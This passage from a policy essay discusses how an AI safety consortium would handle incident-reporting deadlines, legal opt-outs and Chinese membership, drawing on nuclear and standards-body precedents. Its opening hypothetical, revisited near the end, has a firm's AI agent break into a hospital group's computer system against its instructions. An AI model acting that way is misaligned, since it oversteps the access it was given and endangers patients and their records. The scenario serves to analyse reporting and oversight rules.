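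Suppose the hospital that the launching firm's agent broke into belongs to a group whose sites in Los Angeles, New York, Paris and Sydney share one computer system. The agent acted against its instructions. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the firm learns what happened and that its model was responsible. New York's law will have been in force for two months by then.

| Rules | If nobody is hurt | If the system fails and a patient dies |
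|---|---|---|
| California | Probably no report | By 16 March, or within 24 hours if it still threatens lives |
| New York | Probably no report | By 9 a.m. on 4 March |
| EU code of practice | By 6 March, if the breach is serious | By 3 March if critical infrastructure is seriously and irreversibly disrupted, otherwise by 6 March |
| Australia's plan | Undecided | "Rapidly" |

California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which includes a loss of control that causes death or injury. New York allows 72 hours, and its definition closely follows California's. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code is voluntary and Meta refused to sign it, but the EU's AI Act still requires developers of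 the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

The gap in the first column is more worrying. An agent could read thousands of patients' records without triggering either American law, provided nobody was injured and the firm saw no wider catastrophic risk. A consortium's rule on unauthorised entry would add most in that case. In the second column, the consortium's 72-hour deadline for a first report would be a day later than the EU's shortest deadline, so its rules should require a report within 72 hours or by the earliest legal deadline, whichever comes first.

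A firm with several reporting deadlines can obey them all by meeting the shortest, but it may face a conflict if the consortium tells it to wait. Suppose the independent directors decide on 2 March that nobody should disclose the break-in until the firm has fixed the flaw, because other attackers might exploit it. They may be right about the danger, and they can stop the secretariat from publishing, but they can't release the firm from its duty to tell the EU by 3 March. A court would not enforce a contract that required the firm to break the law, and the regulator would fine the firm, not the directors.

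The consortium's confidentiality promises have the same limit. Members can agree not to use a firm's report against it, but they can't promise that a government won't. The review of the Medicare incident recommended exploring "limited use" protections, which would restrict how officials could use what a company disclosed. Australia's government accepted the recommendation without saying what the protections would be. A firm that reports to the consortium should therefore assume that regulators and plaintiffs may eventually see the report.

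### A legal opt-out that isn't a veto

National laws sometimes forbid what the consortium requires. American export controls can prevent a firm from giving technical details to a foreign evaluator. China's 2021 rules on security flaws bar people from disclosing unpublished flaws in a network product to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If those rules cover AI models, which is uncertain, a Chinese member could break the law by reporting an unpublished flaw to the consortium.

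Members therefore need a right to opt out on legal grounds, but a firm with a launch in three weeks will be tempted to use it. Its lawyers could write a letter warning that a new test creates "antitrust risk". After *Buist*, the firm could easily get such a letter, and it would be hard to call the letter dishonest.

The most important safeguard is that the opt-out should only excuse the firm from an act, without changing a test result or blocking a decision for everyone else. If export controls keep the consortium's evaluators away from the model, the consortium should list the model as untested and the firm should not receive a certificate. The firm then gains nothing from a weak legal argument unless its customers don't care about certificates.

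The firm should also have to name the law and the exact act it forbids or requires. A court order or clear statutory ban should be enough, but a general fear of being sued should not. An outside lawyer chosen by the independent directors could check the claim within 48 hours. If the lawyer agrees, the firm would have to offer the nearest legal substitute, such as an evaluator of an approved nationality or a report with the controlled details removed. Where a government can grant permission, the firm should apply for it within a week and renew its claim every three months.

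Competition law needs separate treatment because it could affect almost every joint decision. If an outside lawyer finds that a delay is probably illegal, the consortium should suspend the rule for all seven firms and seek advice from the government. Excusing only one firm would leave the other six breaking the same law. The launching firm could use this process to stop a delay, but not to stop the test or the publication of its result.

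Lawyers will disagree about what some duties require. During the 48 hours, the firm should follow whichever course is easier to reverse. For example, it should withhold a document if the duty to send it is unclear, because it can't take the document back once sent. A report to a government should go out on time even if the firm's lawyers later decide it wasn't necessary.

### A nuclear association that crossed the Cold War

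The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) shows that a safety body can include firms from countries hostile to each other. Soviet and Western operators helped found it in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. Members joined through regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, while a small office in London coordinated the work. Members visited one another's plants and kept the reports confidential, as did members of the American institute on which WANO drew.

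The regional design made it easier for operators to join, because they could deal mainly with people they trusted. It also gave the centres so much independence that the London office had little power to make a lenient centre stricter. The owner of the Fukushima plant belonged to the Tokyo centre when a tsunami caused three of the plant's reactors to melt down in March 2011. A stronger central office might not have prevented the accident, because WANO's reviews had concentrated on how people ran their plants, and much of the problem at Fukushima was with the plant's flood defences.

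WANO's members agreed on reforms that October at a meeting in Shenzhen, China. Every plant would have a review at least once every four years, and reviewers would look at emergency plans and some aspects of design. The London office would get more staff and do more to make the centres consistent. Members gave the London office this authority only after a disaster, and WANO still could not close a plant.

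An AI consortium could have a Chinese centre test Chinese models and an American centre test American models, using the same methods. To avoid WANO's early weakness, the consortium should let a central team send some models to both centres and publish any differences in the results. The weights of these models would already have to be public, so that nobody had to export anything secret. A developer could also change centres if politics required it, as Ukraine's nuclear operator did after Russia's invasion, when it moved from WANO's Moscow centre to the one in Paris.

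The comparison has limits. AI developers compete directly, so they would also find the American institute hard to copy. Governments see advanced AI as a military asset, so they are likely to restrict what evaluators can share much more than they restricted advice about running a power plant.

### Huawei and the cost of an American base

In May 2019 the American government put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on a list of companies subject to export restrictions. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body based in New York, then barred Huawei's employees from reviewing or editing papers for its journals. They could still attend meetings and take part in standards work. Chinese scientists protested, and a large Chinese computing society suspended some of its cooperation. The IEEE lifted the restriction less than a week after it became public, once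 the Commerce Department had clarified the rules.

The Institute had applied a rule more broadly than the government required, as cautious lawyers tend to do when a rule is new and the penalties are heavy. American companies in other standards bodies were similarly unsure what they could say in front of Huawei's engineers. In June 2020 the Commerce Department issued a rule that let them share some technology in those bodies. A consortium should ask for such a rule before it admits a Chinese member. If it waits until a dispute, its lawyers may exclude people the law allows to stay.

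RISC-V International maintains an open specification for the basic instructions that a computer processor carries out, and its members include American and Chinese companies. In 2020 it moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland because some worried that it might lose members to American restrictions, though it had not lost any that way.

The move reassured members but had limited legal effect. American companies still had to obey American export controls, and in 2023 several members of Congress urged the government to restrict their work on RISC-V. The organisation is protected mostly by publishing its specifications, since American controls generally don't cover published information. A Swiss address would help an AI consortium in the same limited way. The consortium could share its public test methods with everyone, but Anthropic could not use a Geneva office to send controlled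 model weights to Beijing.

### Including Chinese developers

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their safety work. Zhipu AI had already signed the international commitments made in Seoul that May, which included a promise not to deploy a model if the company could not keep severe risks below thresholds it had set. The Chinese commitments appear to contain no equivalent promise. There is little public evidence of how well the companies have kept either set of commitments.

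These overlapping promises are enough to start work on common test methods, but they do not show that the companies would accept a binding delay. Most American developers have not shown that they would either.

Amodei wants governments to coordinate with China, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and stop Chinese companies from copying American models without permission. China Daily, a state newspaper quoted by Tom's Hardware, called the proposed cooperation a club that had written its membership rules before announcing its guest list. The newspaper speaks for a government with a stake in the matter, but a Chinese developer could reasonably object to a standard that its rivals wrote partly to stay ahead of it.

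A consortium could deal with this by giving Chinese developers different rights over different decisions. They could propose, draft and vote on public test methods, where they have expertise and where excluding them would invite a competition complaint, but they should not automatically receive unpublished attack methods. Chinese law requires makers of network products to report flaws in those products to the government within two days, so a confidential warning might not stay confidential. American members would share less information if they feared that.

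Emergency notices can be much narrower. If a Chinese developer's agent enters a hospital in Ohio, the hospital needs only the fixed list of facts that members have agreed to share with victims, none of which has to reveal how the model works. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and a secretariat could use that channel when a company's lawyers would not let the company contact a foreign victim directly. The governments could still delay a message, so the consortium should ask members in advance which facts they can send without permission.
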